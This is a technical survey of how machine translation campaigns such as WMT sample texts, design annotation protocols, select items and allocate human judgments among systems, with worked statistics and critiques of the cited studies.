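Even perfectly consistent annotators can produce different rankings if they judge different texts. *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Lo and Knowles, 2023) isolates this effect by replacing the annotators with automatic metrics. The paper ranks the systems once on the full test set and once on the part that WMT's annotators judged between 2019 and 2022. Because a metric gives the same translation the same score every time, any change in the ranking must come from the choice of texts.

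In many of these evaluations, WMT chose whole documents separately for each system. In some earlier campaigns, annotators covered as little as 12.5% of the test set, so two systems could be compared on entirely different sentences. When documents were chosen this way, the order of at least two systems changed in 74% to 86% of translation directions, depending on the metric.

Lo and Knowles propose taking a continuous passage from every document, in proportion to its length, and using the same passages for all systems. If the budget covers 40% of the test set, annotators judge about 40% of each document. In a typical simulation with the same budget as WMT's, the order of the systems changed in 42% to 63% of translation directions. These percentages count any swap, even between nearly equal systems, so many of the changes may have been trivial.

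The proposal differs from WMT's method in two ways, and the comparison doesn't show how much each one matters. Other results suggest that choosing whole documents caused much of the instability in WMT's rankings. When WMT had instead drawn single segments separately for each system, its rankings were about as stable as the proposed method's. But annotators then lose the surrounding text, which they need to judge high-quality translations.

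The sample can also favour one kind of text. In 2022, WMT limited passages to ten segments in some languages. In Ukrainian-to-Czech, documents of 50 segments or more made up 19% of the test set but only 4% of what annotators judged, so a system that handles long documents well would have gained little from that strength.

Sentences from one document also carry less information than the same number from different documents, because they share a topic and a style. Freitag and colleagues simulated 900 ratings per English-to-German system and found that the system ranking was more accurate when annotators judged three consecutive sentences per document and covered more documents.

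They also estimated how many MQM ratings are needed to rank ten systems reliably. Their target was an average Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data, which allows about two of the 45 system pairs to be in the wrong order. This took 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. These figures assume one rating per sentence and the same sentences for every system, but not the same annotators. Grouping the work by annotator should reduce the number of ratings needed.

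The estimates date from 2021 and describe systems from 2020, so they are too low for a campaign whose systems are closer in quality. Reaching the Chinese-to-English figure at three sentences per document would also take 1,240 documents, but the test set had only 155.

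## How the annotation task changes the noise and cost of a judgment

Organisers can also change how annotators make each judgment. They can show annotators several translations at once, give them more time, have a second person revise the marks, or let a machine mark likely errors in advance. Each change affects how noisy a judgment is and how long it takes.

### Resolution per hour

For a fixed number of annotator hours, the square of the gap in standard errors is proportional to:

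resolution per hour = gap² / (σ² × time per judgment)

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the score differences. The number of judgments needed to distinguish two systems is proportional to σ² divided by the square of the gap between their mean scores. A protocol that takes twice as long per judgment therefore has to halve the variance, or widen the gap by 41%, to keep the total cost the same. If it also requires experts who earn twice as much, it has to cut the variance to a quarter or double the gap.

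Reducing the time per judgment usually helps more than reducing annotator noise by the same proportion, because annotator noise is only part of σ². In the 2019 WMT data that Wei and Jia analysed, annotator noise would make up 71% of the variance of the difference between two systems' scores if their true scores had a correlation of 0.5. Halving the noise variance would reduce the total variance by 36%, which is worthwhile only if each judgment takes less than 55% longer.

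Studies of annotation protocols often emphasise agreement between annotators, which can be misleading. Annotators agree well when they all overlook the same errors or all accept the same machine's suggestions. Disagreement measured in points also falls when annotators use a narrower part of the scale, but this doesn't make systems easier to tell apart if the gaps between their scores shrink just as much.

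ESA was developed to make better use of annotators' time. In the original study, Kocmi and colleagues had separate groups score the same English-to-German translations with ESA and MQM. ESA annotators, who didn't have to categorise errors, typically took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so an MQM judgment cost nearly three times as much. Both protocols ordered about 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM evaluation.

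The choice of annotators had a larger effect on the number of errors found. WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment in these translations, while the new MQM group marked 0.53. Two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00.

Speed also varies greatly between studies. Later experiments report average or median times of about two and a half minutes per ESA judgment. Software may account for some of the variation. In a small test in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), ten bilingual annotators averaged 145 seconds per ESA judgment in WMT's older interface and 124 seconds in a new one, although the difference is within the margin of error. Two protocols' times are therefore comparable only if they come from the same study.

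### Two translations side by side

Suppose systems A and B make the same minor mistake when translating a sentence. An annotator who sees the two translations on different days might mark the mistake in A and overlook it in B, so A loses a point for an error both systems made. Seeing the translations together makes this less likely.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* tests this with ordinary MQM and two alternatives. In side-by-side MQM, annotators mark errors in two translations of the same text at once. In side-by-side ranking, they only say whether the two translations are about the same or one is better or much better. For each of two language pairs, the researchers picked five pairs of systems that were close in quality according to an automatic metric.

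Annotators were much more consistent when they could see both translations. They consistently marked 68% of the errors that occurred in both, up from 27%, in Chinese to English, and 79%, up from 45%, in English to German. Consistency also rose for systems that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%, respectively. However, the ordinary MQM data came from 2023 and the side-by-side data from 2024, so another year of practice may explain some of the improvement.

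Greater consistency didn't separate more systems at the 5% threshold. The published p-values fall below 5% for six of the ten pairs with both ordinary and side-by-side MQM. Side-by-side ranking separated eight pairs, at an estimated two-thirds of the cost of ordinary MQM. At a stricter threshold of 2%, ordinary MQM separates four pairs, side-by-side MQM five and ranking six. Ranking therefore separated the most pairs for its cost in these ten comparisons, although the paper describes it as less able to capture subtle differences.

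Ten comparisons are too few to be conclusive, and the protocols gave different results for one of them. The English-to-German system ONLINE-A scored significantly better than ONLINE-Y under both forms of MQM, but ONLINE-Y was slightly, though not significantly, better under ranking. Annotators in the ranking task often called these two systems' translations equal, so they may not have recorded small differences.

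Side-by-side ranking suits a developer comparing two versions of a system. It is less convenient for a campaign with twenty systems, because a choice between two translations doesn't show how good either one is.

### Several translations on one screen

In Contrastive ESA, which WMT adopted for its 2026 campaign, annotators see several translations together but still score each one separately. The screen displays a source document in segments, with each system's translation in a separate column. Annotators mark minor and major errors in every column and score each translated segment from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

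Written descriptions define the scores. A score of 85 or more means that the translation reads naturally, keeps the full meaning and needs little or no proofreading. A score from 45 to 60 means that the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. A score of 20 or below means that the translation would have to be redone from scratch. Annotators can return to earlier screens and change their scores.

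*Contrastive ESA* reports two experiments in which professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations of 97 segments from WMT 2025. The first tested the new instructions and scale with only one translation on the screen. Disagreement between annotators, measured as the average difference between two people's scores for the same translation, fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. The stability of the system ranking was practically unchanged (0.964 with the old version and 0.962 with the new one), although the paper claims that it improved.

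The second experiment compared screens showing one, two, three or four translations. It covered nine machine translation systems and one human translation, and two sets of annotators judged everything. Each annotator saw all translations of a document in the same layout. In the table, stability is the average rank correlation between rankings from part of the data and the full ranking. The last column gives the difference between the highest and lowest system averages.

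| Outputs per screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators | Annotators' disagreement with themselves | Stability | Range of system averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 | 22.4 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 | 16.5 |

The paper recommends showing annotators three outputs together, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one. Annotators can read the source once for all three translations. This reduced the time by 47% for news and 29% for narrated videos, but screenshots of social media posts took as long with three outputs as with one.

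Disagreement fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but the range of system averages shrank by about the same proportion, because the weakest system gained 6.5 points and the top system only 2.8. How well an evaluation can tell systems apart depends on the size of the gaps relative to the noise, so the two changes roughly cancel out. With three outputs, annotators disagreed with themselves slightly more than with one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

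Changing the screen layout therefore mostly saves time. It cuts the time per judgment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, so annotators can make 45% more judgments per hour, which lowers the minimum detectable effect by 17%.

The experiment didn't settle which system was best. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Algharb by 0.3 points with one output per screen, 0.6 with three and 0.1 with four, while Algharb led by 0.8 with two. The human translation's position changed more, from fifth and 4.9 points behind Gemini with one output per screen to third and 1.9 points behind with three. Someone testing a claim of human parity could reach a different conclusion depending on the layout.

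A good translation can also look worse when shown beside a better one. In the experiment, the same translation appeared on different screens with different neighbours, and on average it scored about half a point lower next to stronger ones. With three outputs per screen, the drop was 0.6 points when the researchers compared screens by the best neighbour's score and 1.4 points when they used the neighbours' average score. A translation's position on the screen made little difference.

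Half a point is small compared with most gaps in the experiment, but not compared with the gap between Gemini and Algharb. Choosing the neighbours at random largely solves the problem for two nearly equal systems, because both then appear beside equally good translations on average. A fixed arrangement that always put one of them next to the best translations could reverse their order.

### Slower judgments by experts

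Popov and colleagues instead made each judgment slower. In their protocol, RATE (EMNLP 2025), annotators mark each error, assign it to one of eleven categories and rate its severity from 1 to 5. They then score the translation separately for accuracy (how faithful it is to the source) and fluency (how naturally it reads).

Thirteen professional linguists used RATE to evaluate 497 segments from the 2024 English-to-Russian campaign. They judged eight translations of each segment together, one by a human and seven by the top machine translation systems. A second group of in-house annotators judged the same translations with ESA, also eight at a time. These annotators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they weren't required to have a translation degree or experience.

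The table compares both groups with WMT's original annotators. Popov and colleagues formed one set of clusters from the 0–100 scores, averaging accuracy and fluency for RATE, and another from the error marks, using the MQM formula. The fifth row leaves out Llama3-70B, which scored far below the rest.

| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
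| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Clusters from scores | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters from error marks | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Range of the top seven averages | 4.9 points | 8.0 points | 9.6 points |

RATE clearly found more differences than WMT's annotation of the same sample, but the annotators, the time they took, the instructions and the number of translations on the screen all changed along with the protocol. The in-house group used the same basic protocol as WMT and reached six clusters. RATE reached seven, but it took 2.6 times as long and used experts who earned double the hourly wage, so each judgment cost about five times as much. Careful annotators and a better screen layout may therefore explain most of the improvement.

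The comparison of times is also uncertain, because the 34-second figure may not describe the WMT annotators who judged these Russian translations. It matches the figure from the original English-to-German study of ESA, and Popov and colleagues don't break it down by type of text, although they do so for their own groups.

### The same hours spent on quick judgments

If the times are roughly right, annotating all 3,976 outputs with RATE took about 418 hours. At 34 seconds each, annotators could make about 44,000 quick judgments in the same time, or 5,500 per system. If the score differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of about 0.5 points would be significant. Five of the seven gaps between neighbours in WMT's ranking were larger than that. If those were the true gaps, the quick judgments would separate the systems into six clusters, nearly as many as with RATE.

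A rough calculation with the formula for resolution per hour supports the same conclusion. The top seven systems were about twice as far apart with RATE as with WMT's scores, which has the same effect as collecting nearly four times as many judgments. But each RATE judgment took eleven times as long, so RATE would give more resolution per hour only if its scores were also much less noisy.

Quick judgments on this scale would need about 5,500 segments instead of 497, and good new texts add to the cost. Repeating judgments of the same segments helps less. Popov and colleagues collected three in-house ESA judgments per output, which together took about 7.4 minutes, longer than one RATE judgment, but did not divide the systems into more clusters.

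Collecting more quick judgments also won't show that one system makes more subtle errors than another if hurried annotators consistently miss those errors. WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the RATE experts found. The experts' marks covered 90% of WMT's, but this figure overstates the overlap because it counts every segment on which WMT's annotators marked nothing as fully covered.

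The rankings differ partly because the protocols measure different things. The human translation came third in WMT's scores for this sample and first with RATE, just ahead of the machine translation system Dubformer. RATE ranked Dubformer first and the human translation third on accuracy, but the human translation led by 3 points on fluency. WMT's instructions put more weight on preserving meaning, while RATE's average gives fluency half the weight, so a larger WMT-style evaluation might not have produced the RATE ranking.

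The number of clusters is also a poor guide to how different the systems are. Under RATE, the human translation scored 83.94 and Dubformer 83.87, while Unbabel-Tower70B scored 78.56 and Yandex 78.34. With eight systems in seven clusters, only one pair can be tied, so at least one of these small gaps counted as significant. A comparison of averages over 497 segments could detect a gap of 0.22 points only if the score differences had a standard deviation of about 2.5 or less. The Wilcoxon test can detect smaller gaps, but such gaps are weak evidence of which translation readers would prefer.

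Most of the study's authors work at Yandex, whose translation system was among the eight. It came fifth overall under both WMT and RATE. RATE ranked it sixth for accuracy and third for fluency, so the paper's argument that existing protocols undervalue fluency favours Yandex's system. The argument may still be right, but a replication by people with no system in the ranking would be more convincing.

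### Revising another annotator's marks

A second annotator can check the first one's work instead of starting again. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MQM Re-Annotation*, using news translations from WMT 2023. Three professionals marked errors in each translation. One then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. None of them knew where the marks they were revising had come from.

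In a second pass, annotators kept 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged and 62% to 67% of other people's. Even when revising their own work, they added 30 to 41 new marks for every 100 existing ones, so the main benefit of the second pass was finding missed errors.

Revision also made separate groups of annotators agree more. For English-to-German translation, two first-pass annotations agreed about 57% of the time on which of two translations was better or whether they tied. When both annotations were revised, agreement rose to about 65%. For Chinese-to-English, it rose from 53% to 57%.

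Whether revision is a good use of annotators' time depends on how long it takes, which Riley and colleagues don't report for human marks. If it takes half as long as the first pass, the same hours could cover 50% more segments without revision. With the 2019 variances used above, revision would have to remove 47% of the annotator noise to match the benefit of those extra segments. The study measured agreement rather than how many systems each option could separate, and it didn't compare revision with averaging two independent sets of marks.

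Revision makes more sense when each item needs its own accurate annotation. Riley and colleagues suggest using it to create data for testing automatic metrics, especially those that mark individual errors.

The second annotator may also trust the first too much. Riley and colleagues added false marks to one document per language pair, labelling one or two words that no annotator had objected to as major errors. Annotators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. The typical annotator kept a smaller share, but one kept 79%.

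### Errors marked in advance by a machine

A machine can mark errors first at almost no cost. The annotator then corrects the marks and, in ESA, gives the final score. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested this on the same 207 English-to-German segments per system as the original ESA study, using marks from GEMBA, a method that prompts GPT-4 to list errors.

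Their headline result is that the time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. But annotators who started with machine marks ended up with more than three times as many marked errors per segment, mostly because the machine had already marked them. The time per segment fell only 10%, from 58 to 52 seconds. Riley and colleagues found similarly small savings when professionals revised machine marks in MQM: 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. Annotators still have to read the source and the translation when errors are already marked.

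The larger gain was in consistency. Zouhar and colleagues drew small samples from their data and checked how often a sample ranked two systems in the same order as the full data. With 40 segments, the rankings matched 92.4% of the time with machine marks, 90.3% for ordinary ESA and 86.3% for MQM. They estimate that 2,000 assisted judgments could replace 2,500 ordinary ones. With the shorter time per segment, this would cut annotator hours by 28%.

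This saving is valid only if a more consistent ranking is also more accurate, and machine marks can increase consistency without improving accuracy. GEMBA alone scored 93.1% on the same measure. If its marks push all annotators in the same direction, the annotators will agree more even when GEMBA is wrong. Average scores also dropped from 81.8 to 76.7 with GEMBA's marks, which suggests that the marks influenced how people scored.

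Zouhar and colleagues report that both GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted annotators ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. WMT's own MQM annotators had ranked the human translation first. They suggest using marks from two different language models to reduce the risk that a model favours its own translations, though the ranking alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 did so.

Annotators showed little sign of accepting the machine's marks without thinking. They made about as many corrections at the end of their work as at the beginning. After a document in which the machine had missed an obvious error, they accepted 73% of its marks, compared with 84% in the document before.

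The results were less reassuring when Zouhar and colleagues planted damaged translations, like those WMT used in 2024, and left the damage unmarked. Assisted annotators marked the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators. But they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without assistance. ESA ranks systems by their scores, so the scoring result matters more. The two groups were made up of different people, which may explain part of the difference.

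The effect of machine marks probably depends on how thorough the annotators already are. In Riley and colleagues' study, professionals working alone found 2.7 times as many errors as the machines, so machine marks made up only a small part of their final annotations. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, unassisted annotators found less than a third as many errors as GEMBA. Machine marks can help these less thorough annotators most, but also influence them most.

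Organisers could save more by not showing annotators some translations at all. GEMBA marked no errors in 24% of the outputs, and when annotators marked none either, they gave these outputs an average score of 95. Zouhar and colleagues calculate that skipping the outputs GEMBA left unmarked would save almost a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. But annotators found errors in 12% of these outputs. When the best systems make few obvious mistakes, the differences between them may lie in the errors GEMBA missed.

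## Choosing which items to annotate

An item that every system translates perfectly can't help rank them, so annotators' time is better spent on other items. A crude way to choose items is to skip outputs in which a machine finds no errors. More refined methods score every item before annotation begins.

Suppose systems A and B translate 60% of items equally well. On the other 40%, A leads by an average of 2.5 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. Over all items, A's average lead is 1 point and the standard deviation is 12.7. Detecting that lead at 5% significance with 80% power requires a random sample of about 1,270 items. About 760 of these would be items that both systems translate equally well, which don't help show which system is better. If the organisers could identify such items in advance and leave them out, they would need to judge only about 500.

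Nobody can recognise informative items perfectly, but even imperfect selection helps. Raising the share of informative items in the sample from 40% to 60% would cut the number needed to about 840.

The most useful items to annotate are those on which the better system wins reliably. The number of items needed depends on the variance divided by the square of the gap between the systems, so choosing items with twice the gap doesn't reduce that number if the standard deviation also doubles.

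### Scoring items before anyone annotates them

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, treat selection as an optimisation problem. They look for the subset of a test set that fits the budget and on which human scores would rank the systems most nearly as they would on the whole set. To make this manageable, they give each item a utility score and assume that a subset's value is the sum of its items' utilities. If every item costs the same, the organisers can then annotate the items with the highest utility first and stop when the budget runs out. The sum ignores overlap between similar items, but early attempts to allow for overlap didn't improve the results.

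They compared five utility scores, all of which a computer can calculate once the systems have produced their outputs:

- **Difficulty** is the average score that an automatic metric gives the systems on the item, with the lowest averages ranked first.
- **Variance** is the spread of the metric's scores across the systems.
- **Consistency** is the correlation between the metric's ranking of the systems on this one item and its ranking of them on the whole test set.
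- **Diversity** measures how much the systems' outputs differ from each other. It needs a program that compares texts, but no quality metric.
- **Difficulty × discrimination** comes from item response theory, which test designers developed for comparing students.

Item response theory gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, a discrimination and a maximum achievable score:

predicted score = maximum / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

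A computer adjusts these values until the predictions match the metric's scores as closely as possible. Discrimination determines how sharply an item separates systems of similar ability. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and two systems' abilities lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below an item's difficulty. Their predicted scores differ by 5 points if the discrimination is 1, and by 24 points if it is 5.

### How much annotation selection saves

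Zouhar and colleagues tested the scores on nine language pairs from WMT 2023, using subsets of 5% to 50% of each test set. People had already judged the items, so the researchers could compare each subset's ranking of the systems with the ranking from the full test set. Their measure compares the p-values that the subset and the full test set give for each pair of systems, so a subset scores lower for misplaced confidence in the order of two systems as well as for reversing it. The table shows how many items each method needed to match random selection, as a percentage of the random sample.

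| Utility score | Outputs available | Source text only |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 85% | 107% |
| Variance | 81% | 97% |
| Consistency | 71% | 90% |
| Diversity | 77% | 79% |
| Difficulty × discrimination | 87% | 92% |

The last column is for organisers who must choose texts before any system has translated them. Language models trained on data from earlier campaigns predicted each utility from the source text. Selecting by predicted diversity still saved about a fifth of the items, but selecting by predicted difficulty took slightly more items than random selection.

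Consistency also did best on summaries by 17 systems, again needing 71% of the items. Difficulty × discrimination needed 99.5%, so a method that works for one task may not work for another.

These savings may not apply to the systems at the top of a ranking, because the measure averages over all pairs, and most pairs in a WMT campaign are fairly easy to tell apart. The savings also depend on a good metric. When the researchers replaced theirs with BLEU or chrF, which count matching words or characters, selection did no better than chance.

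Annotating fewer items also doesn't always take fewer hours. In data from the original ESA study, some items took under 10 seconds and others more than 3 minutes, and items with low metric scores tended to take longer (a correlation of 0.33). Zouhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a limit on estimated annotation time rather than the number of items. Random selection then scored 93.9% on their measure, 2.3 points more than before, probably because the program now favoured short items. The best method, variance, scored 94.8%, so choosing informative items added only 0.9 points, less than random selection had gained from the new limit.

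Choosing high-variance items can also work much worse than choosing at random. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, used the scores of twelve audio models to choose items from about 16,000, then tested the choice on six other models. With 200 high-variance items, the correlation with the full benchmark scores was 0.80, compared with 0.96 for 200 random items. Only the random samples were balanced across the benchmark's 40 tasks, which may explain much of the difference. The benchmark scores were mostly automatic, so the result is only indirect evidence about human evaluation.

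### Predicting difficulty from the source text

WMT's organisers have to choose source texts months before they see any translations. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* defines a text's difficulty, for a given system and target language, as the score humans give that system's translation, with lower scores meaning harder texts. A difficulty estimator has to predict this score from the source text alone.

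The best estimator in the study, Sentinel-src-24, is a language model trained on source texts from WMT campaigns up to 2023 and the human scores of their translations. The researchers tested it on the 2024 campaign. For each system, they correlated the predicted ranking of the texts with their ranking by human score, then averaged the correlations over systems and languages.

Sentinel-src-24 reached a correlation of 0.18. Treating longer texts as harder gave 0.12, and asking GPT-4o to rate the difficulty gave 0.08. All are low, but even a perfect estimator would reach only 0.22 if it had to give each text one score for all systems and languages. Most of the variation in human scores must therefore come from the system, the target language and the annotators.

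Machine systems and human translators also do badly on somewhat different texts. The correlation between two machine systems' scores on the same texts averaged 0.15 to 0.22, depending on the pair, compared with only 0.11 to 0.14 between a machine and the human translator. Choosing texts that machines translate badly could therefore favour the human translation in a test of human parity.

The researchers then used the estimators to pick the hardest texts from the 2024 test set. Average scores fell and fewer translations were perfect, as intended. But this doesn't show that the chosen texts separate systems better, and other figures in the study suggest they may not. The systems' translations differed more from each other on texts that were actually difficult, with a correlation of almost 0.5 between difficulty and diversity. The correlation was below 0.1 for the difficulty that Sentinel-src-24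 predicted. Its predictions correlated much more strongly with text length (0.66), and long texts cost more to annotate.

### Difficulty sampling at WMT 2025

WMT used a newer version, Sentinel-src-25, which was also trained on the 2024 data. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the organisers scored each paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the hardest documents. They then read the selected texts and removed garbled ones. For speech, they started with clips from about 2,700 videos per language. They discarded 90% of the clips after difficulty sampling and about two-thirds of the rest by hand. They applied the method only to news, speech and social media, because they had too little text of the other types to choose from.

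After the systems had translated everything, the organisers made a second selection based on diversity. They used chrF to measure how similar the translations of each segment were and sent the half with the least similar translations to annotators. In the 2023 data of Zouhar and colleagues, selecting items by diversity reduced the annotation needed and selecting by predicted difficulty did not, so the second selection may have helped more than the first. But Zouhar and colleagues were choosing from a finished test set, while WMT was choosing from a much larger pool of raw text, where removing easy material may be more useful.

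The top systems were further apart in 2025 than in 2024, but too much else changed between the two campaigns to attribute the wider gap to difficulty sampling.

Comparing types of text within the 2025 campaign doesn't settle the question either. Literary texts, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty, usually received the highest scores. In English-to-Chinese, the top system averaged 98.3 on literature, 87.7 on news and 83.7 on speech. But all the English literary segments came from two chapters of one amateur story, and the speech transcripts contained recognition errors. A proper test would have the same annotators judge the same systems on both a random set of texts and a set sampled for difficulty.

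A later study, *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), comes closer by keeping the system fixed. Annotators judged one system's translations of the 2024 and 2026 WMT test sets in nine languages. The share of segments with at least one major error rose from 15.8% to 24.0%. It rose from 14.2% to 34.9% in Spanish, hardly changed in Italian, and fell from 29.9% to 19.3% in Korean. The two evaluations took place in different months with slightly different annotators. The study's lead author also organises the WMT task.

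If two close systems differed only on segments with major errors, a rise in the share of such segments from 15.8% to 24.0% would cut the number of segments needed by about a third. But the two systems might make the same errors, and data from a single system can't rule that out.

### Hard items and typical inputs

A test set of hard items shows which system is better on hard inputs, which may not be the system that is better on typical ones. Suppose 80% of a customer's texts are easy and B leads by 1 point on them, while A leads by 3 points on the hard 20%. B is better for this customer by 0.2 points on average, but a test set of only hard texts would show A ahead by 3. More judgments on hard texts would not correct this error, because they would only make A's lead look more certain.

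One argument for choosing hard items is that they help developers find a system's weaknesses. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, accepting an input only if at least eight of ten automatic translations of it failed. One input is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine noun, although the nurses must be men. According to the paper, the benchmark isn't meant to estimate a typical user's experience. Such a collection can also become too hard to be useful for ranking systems, because an item that every system fails is as uninformative as one that every system gets right.

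Where hard texts are scarce, a program can make them. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, replaced words in existing texts to raise their predicted difficulty while keeping them grammatical. The average metric score of the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for ordinary paraphrases. But the replacements can change the subject entirely, as when a news sentence about a report on Iraq became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Human readers also found the new texts somewhat less natural, and a system's results on them are weak evidence of how it handles news.

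*TACTICS* (2026) instead proposes sampling texts to cover a list of language phenomena drawn from style guides. The organisers then know which phenomena the test set covers, but not how often each one occurs in users' texts.

### Selection that favours particular systems

Selection can also be unfair to the systems that organisers use to find hard items. Suppose systems A and B are equally good and each fails on a random 20% of items. If the organisers keep only the items on which A failed, A succeeds on none of them and B on 80%.

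Using several systems, or an estimator trained on older ones, weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Sentinel-src-24 predicted scores more accurately than average for the online service ONLINE-B and less accurately for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A test set chosen with it might therefore be harder for ONLINE-B, though the difference could be chance. Because of this bias and the longer annotation times, Zouhar and colleagues advise against selecting by difficulty.

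Selecting items by consistency saved the most annotation in their tests, but it can bias the results toward systems the metric scores higher. Suppose A and B are equally good overall, with A better by 5 points on half the items and B better by 5 on the other half. A metric scores the better translation higher 70% of the time, but happens to score A slightly higher overall. If the organisers select items on which the metric also scores A higher, A will be better on 70% of them, and even perfectly accurate annotators will find a false 2-point lead for A. With twenty systems, the error would usually be smaller because one close pair has little influence on which items are consistent.

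Using a metric to choose items can also hide the errors that the metric misses, which human evaluation is supposed to catch. If the metric gives a bad translation a high score, the item looks easy and annotators may never see it. This is a particular risk with systems like Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used automatic metrics in training.

Diversity doesn't rely on a quality metric, but it saves less than consistency (23% instead of 29%). It can also mislead, because two translations can use different words and be equally good. Averaging diversity over all systems may favour segments on which the weak systems make mistakes, so organisers who mainly want to separate the top few could calculate it from those systems' outputs alone.

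### The cost of correcting for selection

Organisers can select many hard items and still estimate the gap on typical inputs by *reweighting*. They include some easy items, calculate the gap separately for hard and easy items, and average the two gaps, weighting each by how common that group is among typical inputs. This works only if every kind of item has some chance of selection. A strict difficulty cut-off excludes all the easy items, so there are no results on them to weight.

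Reweighting can cancel most of the saving. In the example at the start of this section, A and B are equally good on 60% of items, but the organisers can't know this without checking. The table shows how many items they need if annotators' scores on those easy items differ at random. It assumes that the organisers can tell the easy items from the rest and divide the work between the two groups as efficiently as possible.

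| Standard deviation on easy items | Random sample | Both groups, reweighted | Hard items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,290 | 660 | 500 |
| 5 points | 1,390 | 950 | 500 |
| 10 points | 1,740 | 1,540 | 500 |

If annotators score easy items almost identically, judging a few of them is enough to confirm that the systems are equal on them, and reweighting still saves about half the work. If scores on easy items have a standard deviation of 10 points, reweighting saves only 11%. In that case, most of the apparent saving from judging only hard items comes from assuming, without evidence, that the systems are equal on the easy ones.

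Gan and colleagues used a finer version of reweighting. They grouped similar items, took one from each group and weighted it by the size of the group. With 50 items, the correlation with the full benchmark scores was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a random sample. Their best method formed the groups using several models' scores on every item. This is practical with automatic scoring, but if people had to provide the scores, it would require the annotation that sampling is meant to avoid.

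Fixing the number of items from each type of text is cheaper. It prevents one type, such as speech, from dominating the selection, although the selection can still include unusual texts within each type. When Zouhar and colleagues did this, selecting items by consistency still scored 93.2% on their measure, compared with 91.3% for random selection.

Organisers can also set aside part of the budget for random items. Suppose they choose 100 of 500 items at random and select the other 400. The smallest gap they can reliably detect on the selected items rises only from 2.5 to 2.8 points. The smallest detectable gap on the random items is at least 3.6 points, so those items can reveal a large reversal between hard and typical inputs but not a small one. The random items also give a rough estimate of the share of informative items, which reweighting requires. If the true share is 40%, a sample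 of 100 will usually put it between 30% and 50%.

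## Choosing which systems to judge next

Even with well-chosen items, a campaign that judges every system equally often spends most of its budget on systems that can't win. If fifteen systems receive 100 judgments each, 1,000 of the 1,500 judgments go to the bottom ten. *Dynamic allocation* uses the results so far to choose which system to judge next, so the leading systems get more of the judgments.

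Statisticians call this kind of decision a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a row of slot machines whose payouts the player doesn't know. In the *best-arm* version, the player has a fixed number of pulls and tries to find the machine that pays best, rather than to win as much money as possible along the way. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to human evaluation. Each system is a machine, and a pull means asking an annotator to score that system's output on one more item. The goal is to rank the best systems correctly, with mistakes near the top counting most.

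They simplify the problem by putting the items in a single queue that every system works through from the front. The program then only has to choose a system, because the queue determines the item. Any two systems also share as many judged items as possible. If one has 200 judgments and another has 80, they have 80 items in common.

Zouhar and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard even for someone who already knows every score, so no known method solves all such problems quickly. They therefore look for simple rules that work well.

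### Rank-based sampling

The simplest of their successful rules works in four steps:

1. Annotators judge every system on the first few items, five in the study's simulations.
2. The program ranks the systems by their average scores.
3. It draws the next system at random, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. The current leader is twice as likely to be drawn as the runner-up and fifteen times as likely as the system in fifteenth place.
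4. An annotator judges that system's next item, the program updates the ranking, and the process returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The table shows how this divides 1,500 judgments among fifteen systems if the ranking stays the same throughout. The standard errors assume that each system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With equal shares, every system would get 100 judgments and a standard error of 2.0 points.

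| Rank | Judgments | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 452 | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 226 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 151 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 90 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 45 | 3.0 points |
| 15 | 30 | 3.6 points |

If the systems' scores are independent, the variance of the estimated gap between the top two falls to a third of its value under equal shares. Organisers using equal shares would have to triple the whole budget to get the same precision. The smallest reliably detectable gap between the top two falls from 7.9 points to 4.6, which is still far larger than the gaps between the best translation systems.

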